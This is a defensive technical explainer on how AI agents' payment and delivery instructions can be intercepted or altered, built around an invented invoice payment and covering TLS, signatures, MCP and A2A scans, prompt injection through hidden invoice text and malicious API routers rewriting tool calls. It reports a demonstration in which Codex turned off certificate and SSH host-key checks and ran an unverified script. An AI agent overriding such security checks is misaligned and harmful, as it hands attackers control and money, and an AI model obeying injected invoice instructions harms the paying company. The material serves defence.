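# Protecting AI agents' payment and delivery instructions from interception and tampering

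## How an agent's payment instruction travels and where it can be changed

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A chatbot asked for a travel plan replies with text, while an agent can also buy the tickets and book the hotel (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). In a finance or purchasing department, the actions are payments, orders and changes to supplier records. Each one starts as a short message that passes through several programs before any money or goods move. Whoever controls one of those programs, or a connection between two of them, may be able to change the bank account, the amount or the delivery address. Security engineers use the term "man-in-the-middle attacker" for someone between two parties who can read, change, drop or repeat their messages while each party believes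 it is talking to the other.

The discussion below uses one invented example. A company's agent pays invoice 4417, for EUR 48,200, to a supplier's IBAN (international bank account number). It also orders 40 laptops for delivery to the company's warehouse. An attacker could redirect the money or the laptops by changing a single field, the IBAN or the delivery address, without breaking into the bank.

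### Tool calls, sessions and two protocols

The model cannot reach a bank by itself. It produces text, and a tool call is a piece of that text with a fixed structure: the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The agent's program reads the tool call, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, which then chooses the next step. For invoice 4417 the call might look like this (the tool is invented, and the sketch leaves out some metadata):

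```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_payment",
            "arguments": {"invoice": "4417",
                          "amount": "48200.00",
                          "currency": "EUR",
                          "iban": "DE89370400440532013000"}}}
```

Nothing in the payment instruction marks the IBAN, a string of 22 characters, as more important than the rest. The check digits near its start catch typing errors, but they don't reveal that an attacker has substituted their own IBAN, because that IBAN has correct check digits too.

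The layout comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to reach tools and data. Anthropic introduced it as an open standard in November 2024, in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). The agent application acts as the host and runs a separate client for each tool server, which can be a program on the same machine or a remote service. By design, a server should not see the whole conversation, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). This limits what a payment server can leak, but it also means an honest payment server may receive an IBAN with no invoice to compare it against.

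Agents can find and message one another through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025. Its first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back it (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). An agent that offers a service publishes an agent card, a document with its identity, skills, network address and login requirements (A2A Protocol, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*). In the example, the company's agent reads the agent card of a laptop seller, asks the seller's agent for a quote and places the order.

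A session is a series of messages that the parties treat as one continuing conversation, which they usually recognise by an identifier or token. MCP used to have its own sessions, in which the server issued an identifier at the start and every later request carried it. The July 2026 version dropped both the identifier and the protocol-level session (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, now issues a handle for it, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses a `basket_id` as its example. This changes little for an attacker, since the handle still points to somebody's basket. If anything, the handle travels further than the old identifier did, because it is now in the text that the agent sends to the model.

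### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption turns a message into data that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts a single connection and detects changes to the data on it. This limit matters for agents because TLS protection ends at the server that receives the message. That server holds the plain text and can change it before forwarding it over a new connection.

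A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, whether a single tool call or a whole archive, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in the IBAN changes about half of the bits. Even an extra space changes the hash, so both sides have to agree on the exact format of the data. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a payment record that contains the hash of invoice 4417 refers to that exact file. A hash alone does not stop an attacker, because whoever replaces the message can compute a new hash and replace that too.

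Digital signatures deal with this using a private key, which stays with its owner, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. The owner's software hashes the message and uses the private key to sign the hash. A receiver checks the message and signature against the public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed since signing. The signature travels with the message through any number of servers, so a bank that knew the company's public key could check an instruction after four services had relayed it, which TLS does not allow.

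Signatures have several limits that recur in payments. A signature doesn't hide a message's contents, so a confidential message still needs encryption. A copy of a signed payment passes the signature check just as the original did, so these messages contain a nonce, a value used only once, which lets the bank recognise a repeat. The receiver also has to know whose public key it holds. On the web, it learns this from a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted authority that a key belongs to a name. Finally, a valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, but not that the IBAN in it belongs to the supplier.

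### The route, connection by connection

The table shows the route both instructions take. Its second and third columns describe what happens when TLS works properly. If it doesn't, anyone on the network path can also read and change the messages.

| Connection | Who can read the message | Who can change it | What would reveal the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice to agent, by email or supplier portal | The supplier, the mail or portal operators, anyone inside either mailbox | The same parties | A comparison with bank details that the company already holds; a call to the supplier on a known number |
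| Agent to model provider, and back | The provider and any API router in between | The same parties | A comparison of the tool call with the original invoice, made outside the model |
| Agent to tool server (MCP) | The server's operator and any gateway that decrypts the traffic | The same parties | A signature that the bank or merchant checks; the bank's own record of the payment |
| Agent to other agents (A2A) | The remote agent and every agent to which it forwards the order | The same parties | A signature by the company's agent over the order, if the final seller checks it |
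| Tool server to bank or merchant | The server's operator, any payment service in between, the bank or merchant | The same parties | The same kind of signature; failing that, a bank statement or order confirmation that reaches the company by another route |

The middle columns match because a program that handles plain text can usually rewrite it. On the network itself, an attacker who can read traffic cannot necessarily change it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its analysis of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed records called mandates to state what a user allowed an agent to buy. In that analysis, an outside attacker positioned on the network path can watch traffic from the start but needs a further compromise to modify it. The paper lists control of a tool server as a separate capability. An attacker with that control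 writes the tool descriptions and results, and so does not need to attack a connection.

The invoice's route is the hardest to protect by technical means because it often starts outside the company's control. An attacker inside the supplier's mailbox can send a convincing invoice with the wrong IBAN from the supplier's real address. Encrypted connections don't prevent this, because they deliver the invoice as the attacker wrote it.

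An attacker between the agent and the model can alter either the agent's request or the model's reply, and an investigator will find different evidence in each case. The agent sends the model the invoice text and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call. If the attacker alters the reply, the model will have chosen the right IBAN but the agent will pay the wrong one, because an agent executes a tampered tool call as it stands (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). If the attacker alters the invoice text on its way to the model, the model will choose the wrong IBAN itself, and its stated reasoning will match the payment. API routers, which forward an agent's requests to model providers and relay the replies, can make either change. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as increasingly reliant on these routers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*,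 the agent cannot tell from outside whether a router returned the provider's exact reply or a substitute.

MCP has a small consistency check on the connection to the tool server. Each web request repeats the tool's name in a header so that gateways can route the request without opening the body. Servers reject the request if the names in the header and body differ, according to the post from Model Context Protocol. This catches an attacker who changes the tool name only in the body, but not one who changes an IBAN, because arguments do not ordinarily appear in the headers. If the tool server runs on the agent's own machine, there may be no network connection to attack, and the risk is in the server program.

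An order can pass through several agents. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* requires HTTPS for A2A traffic in production, but HTTPS protects each connection separately. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that every agent in a chain can read credentials that pass through it. Each agent can also read a delivery address and change it before passing the order on.

The agent cannot observe what happens to a payment instruction after it reaches the tool server. It receives only the result that the server returns. A compromised server can therefore send EUR 48,200 to the attacker and report a completed payment to the supplier's IBAN, even if TLS works correctly on both sides of the server. Comparing records with the seller may not reveal the fraud either. Aviv and colleagues describe deployments in which the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent use the same MCP server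 for product data, prices and basket contents. If an attacker controls that server, the two sides' records may match only because both came from the same false source.

### Four attacks that lead to the same wrong IBAN

Suppose the company discovers on Friday that the EUR 48,200 went to a stranger. The payment record shows the wrong IBAN but not how it got there. Four different attacks could have put it there, and they need different defences, though people often use a single word like "interception" for all of them.

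An attacker on the network path can change a message in transit, for example by replacing the IBAN in the tool call or the warehouse address in the laptop order. Encryption with a proper certificate check prevents this on a single connection. Across several connections, a signature reveals the change if the final recipient checks it. The attacker also has reason to falsify the reply, so that the agent sees the confirmation it expects. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) distinguishes altered arguments from false tool responses and finds both together in 81.9% of the attacks in its main dataset. Because this is a research dataset, the figure is weak evidence of how often thieves do this to live payment systems. TLS also gives no protection against the false responses in the paper's threat model, because they come from a compromised MCP server, which is one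 end of the connection.

An attacker who impersonates an endpoint doesn't need to intercept or alter any messages. The agent sends the correct instruction, properly encrypted, to the attacker, who can then do anything with it. Certificate checks are meant to prevent this, and Red Hat (2025) notes that the A2A specification recommends that an agent check the remote agent's certificate when it connects. But a certificate only ties a key to a name, and the agent may have the wrong name. Ghumare describes attackers who copy a trusted agent card and change only the network address. The attacker's server can hold a valid certificate for its own address, so the check passes. A signature on the card would expose the change, but the company would still have to decide whether it wants to deal with the organisation behind the signing key.

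An attacker can also take over a session that the company's agent opened properly. Suppose the laptop seller's server issues a handle for the basket, and the attacker steals or guesses it. The attacker can then use the handle to call the server's tools and change the delivery address if the server doesn't check whose basket it is. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes this attack as "state handle hijacking" and forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the handle, but it doesn't stop an attacker from guessing a predictable number or finding the handle in a log file. Signing can help more. If each request needs a fresh signature from the agent's private key, and the server accepts only that agent's key for that basket, an attacker can't change the order with the handle alone.

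Prompt injection works through content that the agent reads. *IntentMiner* (2025) defines it as malicious instructions in the input that override the agent's original ones, and gives a poisoned web page as an example. Invoice 4417 might contain a line in white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and that its record should be updated before paying. Encryption protects that line in transit along with the rest of the invoice. If the model follows this instruction, the agent signs a payment to the attacker with a valid signature.

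Encryption and signing can do a lot to protect against the first three attacks but very little against prompt injection. A supplier's signature on the invoice would at least narrow down who could have written the line, and limits that the user signed beforehand can cap the damage. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2, which uses signed mandates, even though they assumed that nobody can forge a signature. They rated eight of these as high risk in at least one kind of deployment, including attacks that poison what an agent reads before anyone signs. No complete public AP2 system was available, so they demonstrated the attacks on their own testbed. The results therefore show that the attacks work, but not how common they are.

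Prompt injection also gets most of the research. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers and found that 66% dealt with injection and other attacks through an agent's input, while 4.7% dealt with the misuse of tools and similar failures at the point of action. A wrong IBAN may often involve no hidden instruction, though a company that relies on this literature could easily assume that it must. A forged invoice can simply state the attacker's IBAN, and the agent then does exactly what its owner asked, but with false data, as a human clerk might. A filter for hidden instructions won't detect such an invoice, so the company has to check the account itself.

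## Encrypting each connection and checking who is at the other end

TLS protects one connection at a time, so the company needs it on its links to the supplier's portal, the model provider, each tool server, each remote agent and the bank. Every TLS connection starts with a handshake, a short exchange in which the two programs agree on secret keys and the client checks the server's identity. The payment instruction goes out after that. The steps below are from TLS 1.3, the current version, published in 2018.

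### A TLS 1.3 connection step by step

Suppose the agent's program connects to a payment tool server at the invented address payments.example.

1. The two sides exchange keys. The client picks a random secret number a and sends the public value g^a, where g is a number that everybody knows and the arithmetic runs modulo a large prime. The server picks b and sends g^b. The client computes (g^b)^a and the server computes (g^a)^b. These are the same number, and both sides derive their encryption keys from it. An eavesdropper sees g^a and g^b but has no practical way to get from them to g^(ab). Most connections now use elliptic curves instead of this arithmetic, but the steps are the same.
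2. The server sends its certificate, already encrypted with the new keys. The client checks that the signatures on it lead back to an authority it trusts, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that it covers the name payments.example.
3. The server proves that it holds the private key. Certificates are public, so anyone can send a copy of one. The server therefore signs a hash of all the handshake messages so far, and the client checks this signature against the public key in the certificate.
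4. Both sides confirm the handshake. Each sends a code computed from the handshake messages and a key derived from the shared secret. If an attacker altered an earlier message, for example to strike the stronger ciphers from the client's list, the codes don't match and the connection ends.
5. The data follows in encrypted records of up to 16,384 bytes. Each record has an authentication tag, usually 128 bits long, that only a holder of the keys can compute. The record's sequence number enters the computation, so the receiver also notices if someone drops, repeats or reorders records.

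Without the certificate and the signature, the encryption would not stop a man-in-the-middle attack. The attacker could carry out one key exchange with the agent and another with the payment server, then decrypt, edit and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. Forwarding the real server's certificate and signature doesn't help the attacker, because the server signed a hash of the messages it saw, which contained the attacker's public value instead of the agent's.

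### Invoice 4417 over HTTP and over TLS

Over plain HTTP, the tool call for invoice 4417 crosses the network as readable text. An attacker who controls a Wi-Fi access point along the route can replace the supplier's IBAN with another German one. Both have 22 characters, so the message length in the HTTP header stays correct. The tool server receives a well-formed request for EUR 48,200 and makes the payment. The attacker then restores the supplier's IBAN in the confirmation, so the agent files a record that looks right. The attacker can also copy any password or token in the request and use it later.

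Over TLS, the attacker sees only encrypted bytes. Changing any of them makes the tag wrong, and the server ends the connection without passing anything to the payment tool. The attacker therefore needs the keys, and to get them must pose as payments.example during the handshake. A certificate the attacker made for payments.example fails because no trusted authority signed it. A genuine certificate for the attacker's own domain fails because the name is wrong, and a copy of the real certificate fails because the attacker can't produce the signature. But if someone has switched off the client's certificate check, the client accepts the certificate the attacker made.

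TLS guarantees that nobody on the path between the client and payments.example can read the data or change it unnoticed, and that the server holds the key for that name. An attacker can still see when messages pass and how long they are, and can cut the connection. If that happens after the server has paid but before its reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and a careless retry pays twice. TLS 1.3 also has an optional feature called early data, which saves time by letting a returning client send its first request with its opening message. An attacker can record early data and send it again, so payment requests shouldn't use it.

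TLS also normally identifies only the server. Anyone can open an encrypted connection to payments.example, so the server needs another way to check whether the caller is the company's agent.

The guarantee doesn't cover what happens to the instruction before or after the connection, for example inside an API router, which ends the encrypted connection by design. It also doesn't ensure that a message is true. In an example from *PCM* (2026), one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order and says that Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 for it. A certificate can show which agent sent the message, but not whether Alice gave that approval.

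### What the protocols require and what scans find

Neither MCP nor A2A requires every server to authenticate its callers. The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The March 2025 version made OAuth 2.1 the framework for logins over HTTP. OAuth is a standard way for users to let a program into an account without giving it the password. The June 2025 version also required a check that each token was meant for the server receiving it. But these rules apply only to servers that choose to have a login, and OAuth was still optional in August 2026, as Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design*. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol's older web transport, HTTP+SSE, doesn't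 require clients to validate certificates.

A2A is stricter about encryption because it requires HTTPS. However, *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that authentication and signatures on agent cards are both optional. Agents that do authenticate do so one connection at a time, according to *A2ABreak* (2026). If the laptop order passes through two agents, the final seller identifies only the second.

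Internet scans have measured missing logins far more often than missing encryption. The clearest encryption figure is from July 2025, when *MCP Security*, by Trend Micro's TrendAI, reported 492 MCP servers on the open internet with neither traffic encryption nor client authentication. This count doesn't show what share of servers were unprotected. A few months later, TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* counted 1,467 exposed servers, 1,227 of which still used HTTP+SSE. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, gives a more recent but weaker indication. It reported 12,520 MCP services in April 2026, 61.5% of which answered at a bare IP address. Certificates normally cover domain names, so a client that connects to a bare IP address usually can't use one to verify the server. But a server that answers at its IP address can still have a valid certificate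 for its domain name.

Figures for missing authentication are more plentiful, and they disagree:

- Zhou and colleagues sent a handshake to 28,715 candidate addresses and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.
- Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, puts the share without authentication at 53% of 8,774 remote servers.
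- Padilla found in one run in July 2026 that 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let anyone call their tools without a credential.

These scans drew their servers from different search engines and directories, so the differences between their results don't show a trend. Padilla's headline figure is much higher, with 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacking OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require an API key. The figure probably also overstates the problem because the audit left out servers that returned an authentication error during the opening handshake.

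In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues had found 285 A2A agents online by December 2025, none of which required authentication. Ten were financial or payment agents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues later probed 36.1 million domains and found just 310 valid agent cards. Their probe used HTTPS, so it would have missed any agent reachable only over plain HTTP. For AI services in general, Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that a Mysterium VPN scan found HTTP-level logins on only 2% of 36,769 exposed endpoints.

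Many of these servers probably have little worth stealing. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, although one let them query more than 5,000 customer records. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's July run, 41.6% were gone three days later, whereas a company would keep its payment system running. Still, Censys counted nine payment-processing services, 36 for billing and invoicing and 12 for logistics and shipping. One, named Mollie after the payment company, advertised a tool called CreatePayment. Censys read the lists of tools without running any, so nobody knows whether a stranger's payment would have gone through.

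A login can be faulty too. Zhou and colleagues tested in depth 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, most often in how the server let new client programs register. These averages are weak evidence about any particular company's servers, and the scans don't cover servers behind a firewall. The company can also check that calls to its own tool servers fail when they are made without credentials, or to an address that begins with `http://`.

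### Software that ignores the certificate check

Programmers have been breaking certificate checks for a long time. In 2012 Martin Georgiev and colleagues tested software other than browsers for *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, and found that Amazon's and PayPal's software kits for merchants would accept false certificates, as would several shopping carts that sent payment details to those companies. One cause was a setting in cURL, a widely used download library, whose correct value was 2. Programmers trying to turn the check on set it to "true", which the software read as 1, and cURL then stopped checking whose name was on the certificate.

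An agent that can run commands can also turn off the certificate check in the middle of a task. Nußer demonstrated this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Network security meets AI*, a post that the security firm HvS Consulting dates to March 2026. Codex had network access and could run commands without approval. Nußer's machine sat between Codex and the internet. It let traffic to OpenAI through so that the model kept working, and redirected all other requests to a local web server with a self-signed certificate, which no authority had vouched for. That server returned instructions for setting up the computer to use a local proxy.

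Nußer then asked for next week's weather in Garching. A person using a browser would have seen a full-page certificate warning. Codex downloaded a script from the false server with the certificate check off and ran it. The script gave the attacker control of the machine and ended the redirection, so Codex's later requests reached the real internet and nothing looked wrong.

For the test of git, a tool programmers use to copy code, Nußer set up a false GitHub that copied whichever project Codex asked for and added a backdoor. Codex correctly suggested that the self-signed certificate came from a man in the middle, but then tried again with verification off and didn't inspect the code it received. The third test used SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. An SSH client stores each server's key from earlier visits and checks it on the next one. When the key didn't match, Codex told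 the client to skip the check and ignore its list of known keys, so the attacker could capture the login credentials.

OpenAI reproduced and confirmed the problem. Codex now uses OpenAI's own web search for weather questions, which blocks the first attack as Nußer staged it. According to Nußer, Codex still tended to ignore certificate errors in command-line downloads, even when installing software with elevated permissions.

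The demonstration covers one agent and reports no success rate or number of runs, so it shows that Codex could behave like this in March 2026 but not how often. Nußer also warns against assuming that sandboxed deployments carry the same risk. However, permissive set-ups are not unusual. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined 11 other agents, including OpenClaw and Cline, and found that none turns on a sandbox by default. There doesn't seem to be a larger published test of how agents treat certificate errors. Such a test would be inexpensive to run, and it would be useful because models have changed a good deal since March.

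How much this matters for invoice 4417 depends on which part of the software opens the connection. When the model produces a `create_payment` call, ordinary program code connects to the tool server and checks the certificate, and the model cannot influence either step. However, an agent with a command line might fetch the invoice from the supplier's portal itself and continue despite a false certificate. The attacker can then supply an invoice with any IBAN. An agent that only pays invoices has little use for a command line, so the company can remove it.

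### Choosing certificates and a place to check them

The company has several ways to decide which certificates its agent accepts, and it can combine them.

| Choice | How it works | What it adds | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public certificates | The client accepts a certificate from any authority on its system's list | Works with strangers, without preparation | An authority makes a mistake, or someone takes over the domain |
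| Private authority | The company signs certificates for its own servers, and the client accepts only those | Outside authorities can't vouch for a false internal server | A thief steals the authority's key, or a client still trusts the public list as well |
| Mutual TLS | The client presents a certificate too, and proves that it holds the key | The server knows which agent is calling | A thief steals the agent's key |
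| Certificate pinning | The client accepts only one stored certificate or key | Rejects even a genuine certificate that has a different key | The server changes its key without notice and the connection stops working |
| Checks outside the agent | A separate proxy makes the outgoing connections and checks the certificates | The agent can't switch the check off | Traffic goes around the proxy, or the proxy itself doesn't check |

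Public certificates are the only realistic option for suppliers and sellers that the company has never dealt with. They prove control of a domain name, which can change owners. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security firm OX reviewed 15,465 indexed MCP servers and found expired domains among them. Whoever registers such a domain next can get a valid certificate for it within minutes, and an agent that still has the old address will connect without any error. OX also found servers behind consumer tunnels, which are services that give a private computer a public address. Some tunnel services decrypt the traffic on their own machines, so the certificate may identify the tunnel company rather than whoever runs the server.

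Mutual TLS can stop an attacker from submitting altered payments even when the agent doesn't check the server's certificate. Suppose the agent connects to an attacker posing as payments.example. The agent signs its handshake with the attacker, who can't reuse the signature with the real server because that handshake is different. The attacker can read the instruction and send back a false confirmation, but can't submit an altered payment as the agent unless the message contains another credential that the server accepts. The supplier goes unpaid and complains, which is much better than EUR 48,200 going to a stranger's account. Mutual TLS doesn't protect downloads in the same way, because an attacker can supply a false invoice without connecting to the real portal. It suits connections between the company's own agent and tool servers, where a private authority can issue both certificates.

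Recommendations for agent protocols often include pinning. *MCP-38* advises it for frequently used servers, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists it, together with mutual TLS, among the controls that Cisco's A2A Scanner specifies. Pinning would catch the expired domain, since the new owner has a different key. But public certificates now last at most 200 days, and the industry plans to cut this to 47 days by 2029, so a client that pins a whole certificate will break several times a year. Pinning only the key lasts longer if the server's operator keeps the same key when renewing and announces any change. Without such an agreement, a key change is likely to interrupt payments and lead someone to turn pinning off.

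All of these choices fail if the agent can turn off its own checks. Requiring the checks in a configuration file isn't enough, because command-line options usually override it, and a filter that blocks known options misses a short program the model writes for itself. The check has to happen somewhere the agent can't control. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (2026) describes a network proxy in Codex that could do this. The proxy blocks every destination that isn't on a list, and it can accept the agent's encrypted connection itself and open a second one to the destination. If the agent then disables its certificate check, this affects only its connection to the proxy. The firewall must also stop the agent from connecting to the internet directly. A web proxy doesn't verify SSH keys, so SSH needs separate treatment, and the simplest is to block it.

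The proxy must also check certificates itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-55436 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the AI Bridge Proxy, which handles AI traffic in Coder, a product for remote development environments. By default, the proxy accepted any certificate on its connection to the Coder server. The flaw affected versions from 2.30.0 until the developers fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-84rm-42xw-mx52* (2026), published in July, rates its severity at 7.4 out of 10 and notes that an attacker would need a position on the path between the proxy and the server. Much as in 2012, the fault lay in ordinary code rather than a model's decision, and one line removed the check for every agent behind the proxy.

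### Company proxies that decrypt traffic

Many companies intercept their own encrypted connections to inspect the traffic. *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (2026) explains that appliances from firms such as Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet end each TLS connection, inspect the plain text and encrypt it again with a certificate from the company's internal authority. Every program on the network has to trust that authority or its connections fail. Codex used to handle certificates separately for logins, requests to the model and streaming, which left gaps. Version 0.129.0 put all three under one setting.

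A failed connection on such a network looks the same as an attack. Turning off the certificate check is the quick fix, but the proper one is to add the internal authority to the agent's trusted list. Regular harmless certificate errors also give operators good reason to stop reading the warnings.

Even when set up correctly, the appliance decrypts invoice 4417 and can rewrite it, so anyone who breaks into the appliance or steals the internal authority's key can do the same. The agent receives only the appliance's certificate, so it depends on the appliance to check the bank's. Inspection also breaks pinning, and it breaks mutual TLS because the appliance doesn't hold the agent's private key. The company would therefore do well to exempt the bank and the payment tool server from inspection, and keep it for general web traffic, where it can detect malicious downloads.

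### Log entries that reveal a disabled check

The agent's command history is the first place to look. Developers legitimately use all the options below for testing, but each one needs an explanation if it appears in the log of an agent that handles payments.

| Where | Entry | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads with curl or wget | `-k`, `--insecure`, `--no-check-certificate` | Accepts any certificate |
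| Git | `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY`, or `http.sslVerify` set to false | Accepts any certificate |
| SSH | `StrictHostKeyChecking=no`, or `UserKnownHostsFile` set to `/dev/null` | Accepts an unknown server key, or ignores the stored ones |
| Python, Node.js and Go programs | `verify=False`, `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0`, `InsecureSkipVerify: true` | Accepts any certificate |
| Any program | An address that begins with `http://` | No encryption, so no certificate to check |

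A search for these strings misses programs that set the same option under another name. A more general sign is a certificate error followed within seconds by a successful connection to the same host, because certificate problems are rarely fixed that quickly.

An attacker can also leave the check on and add a false authority to the trusted list, so that any certificate signed by that authority passes. Logs of the list reveal this. *Agent IDE*, the documentation of a program derived from Codex, describes log entries that record which file of trusted certificates the program loaded, which setting pointed to it and how many certificates it accepted. An unfamiliar path or an unexpected rise in the count is a reason to contact whoever runs the machine.

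Network monitoring is less useful with TLS 1.3, which encrypts the server's certificate. A device that only watches the traffic can't see which certificate the agent received, so the agent's program or a decrypting proxy has to record it. The payment server's log is also useful, because if the agent recorded a payment call at 10:42 and the server has no record of it, the agent was connected to something else. The company should keep these logs on another machine, since an attacker who gets as far as Nußer did can delete any logs on the agent's machine.

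## Services that relay traffic between the agent and its model

To install an API router, a company's developer changes the base URL, the setting that tells the agent's program where to send its requests to the model. The router passes the agent's certificate check because it is now the server the agent is meant to connect to. It ends the agent's TLS connection, reads the request in plain text and opens a second TLS connection to the model provider. The reply comes back the same way. The router is therefore a man in the middle that can rewrite messages without a forged certificate or a stolen key.

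Companies use routers to reach many models through one account, to switch providers when one fails, and to choose the cheapest. Some developers use them because a provider doesn't sell in their country. OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, reports more than 10 million users, according to Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriRouter*. Agent software makes it easy to start using a router. Of the 25 popular agents and chat programs that Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined in *Rewriting the Response Path*, 23 accept the user's own key or a custom address for the model.

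### Routers behind routers

A router can forward requests to another router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends the traffic through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change the messages. The developer configured only the connection to the reseller and can't see the other three.

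The cheapest relays look particularly risky. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found one whose median price was 97.8% below the official list price. It is hard to see how anyone could buy access honestly and resell it at that price.

Using a well-known company as the first router doesn't guarantee that traffic is safe. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, November 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Dragos sent requests through OpenRouter containing API keys and prompts that had never appeared anywhere else. Some of the keys were soon used, and Dragos confirmed leaks at several of the providers to which OpenRouter forwards requests. OpenRouter removed those providers. Customers can ask OpenRouter to use only providers that keep no data, but this relies on each provider's promise. The test found leaks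 rather than altered replies, but a company that runs the model and breaks one promise could break others, so Rašić advises customers to vet specific providers and restrict their requests to those.

### How a changed IBAN reaches the agent

Suppose the router between the company's agent and its model is malicious. Invoice 4417 arrives with the supplier's correct IBAN.

1. The agent sends the invoice text and its list of tools to the router, which forwards them unchanged.
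2. The model reads the invoice and replies with a `create_payment` call that contains the correct IBAN.
3. The router replaces the IBAN and encrypts the reply for the agent. The TLS authentication tag is correct, because the router computed it.
4. The agent's program checks that the tool exists and that its arguments have the right format. The attacker's IBAN is a valid one, so it passes.
5. The program sends the call to the payment tool server over a separate, properly checked connection, and the server pays the attacker.
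6. The agent sends the payment confirmation to the model through the same router. The router puts the supplier's IBAN back, and the model reports that it has paid the supplier.

The last step leaves a trace in the agent's own log of tool calls, which contains the attacker's IBAN. An investigator who reads only the model's summary will miss it, because the summary describes a payment to the supplier.

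Luo and colleagues tested a similar attack on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes banking. Their relay changed tool calls after the model had produced them, and with Claude Opus 4.6 the attack succeeded in 81.2% of the banking cases. A stronger model, such as those Anthropic has released since, wouldn't prevent this, because the relay changes the call after the model has finished. The relay could also have the same model rewrite the explanation around the altered call to match. That roughly doubles the tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) on the affected turns, so an unexplained rise in the bill is a weak warning sign.

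### What 428 routers did

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes how Liu and colleagues measured routers' behavior in practice. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They registered an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it on realistic programming tasks. They executed every returned tool call in a sandbox that recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers also let credentials pass through the routers, including keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS and for an Ethereum wallet holding a little money, and watched for anyone using them.

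| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced a command or software package in a tool call with the attacker's own | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behaviour until a trigger occurred | 0 | 2 |
| Passed on a planted AWS credential that someone then used | 0 | 17 |
| Passed on a planted wallet key that someone used to take the money | 0 | 1 |

The wallet theft cost the researchers less than $50. The two routers that waited for a trigger are more worrying, because short tests can miss them. One behaved normally for 50 requests before it changed anything. The other acted only when the agent was running tools without human approval on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go. A router that changed only payments above EUR 10,000 would pass any test that used smaller sums.

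These numbers come from a commodity market, most of it in Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study didn't cover enterprise gateways. Most of the free routers are built from two open-source templates. Only one of the 28 paid routers was malicious, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18% even if the sample had been random, and it wasn't. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) adds that the credential results don't identify the thief, since any router further along the chain could have leaked the keys.

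Liu and colleagues observed changes to commands and software packages, but not to invoices. They used programming tasks, so a router that only tampers with payments would have had nothing to change. The study shows that some operators rewrite tool calls for gain, but it can't show how often they redirect payments.

### Leaked keys and decoy relays

Honest routers can also expose traffic. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators share access. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven Codex sessions. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had picked up the key.

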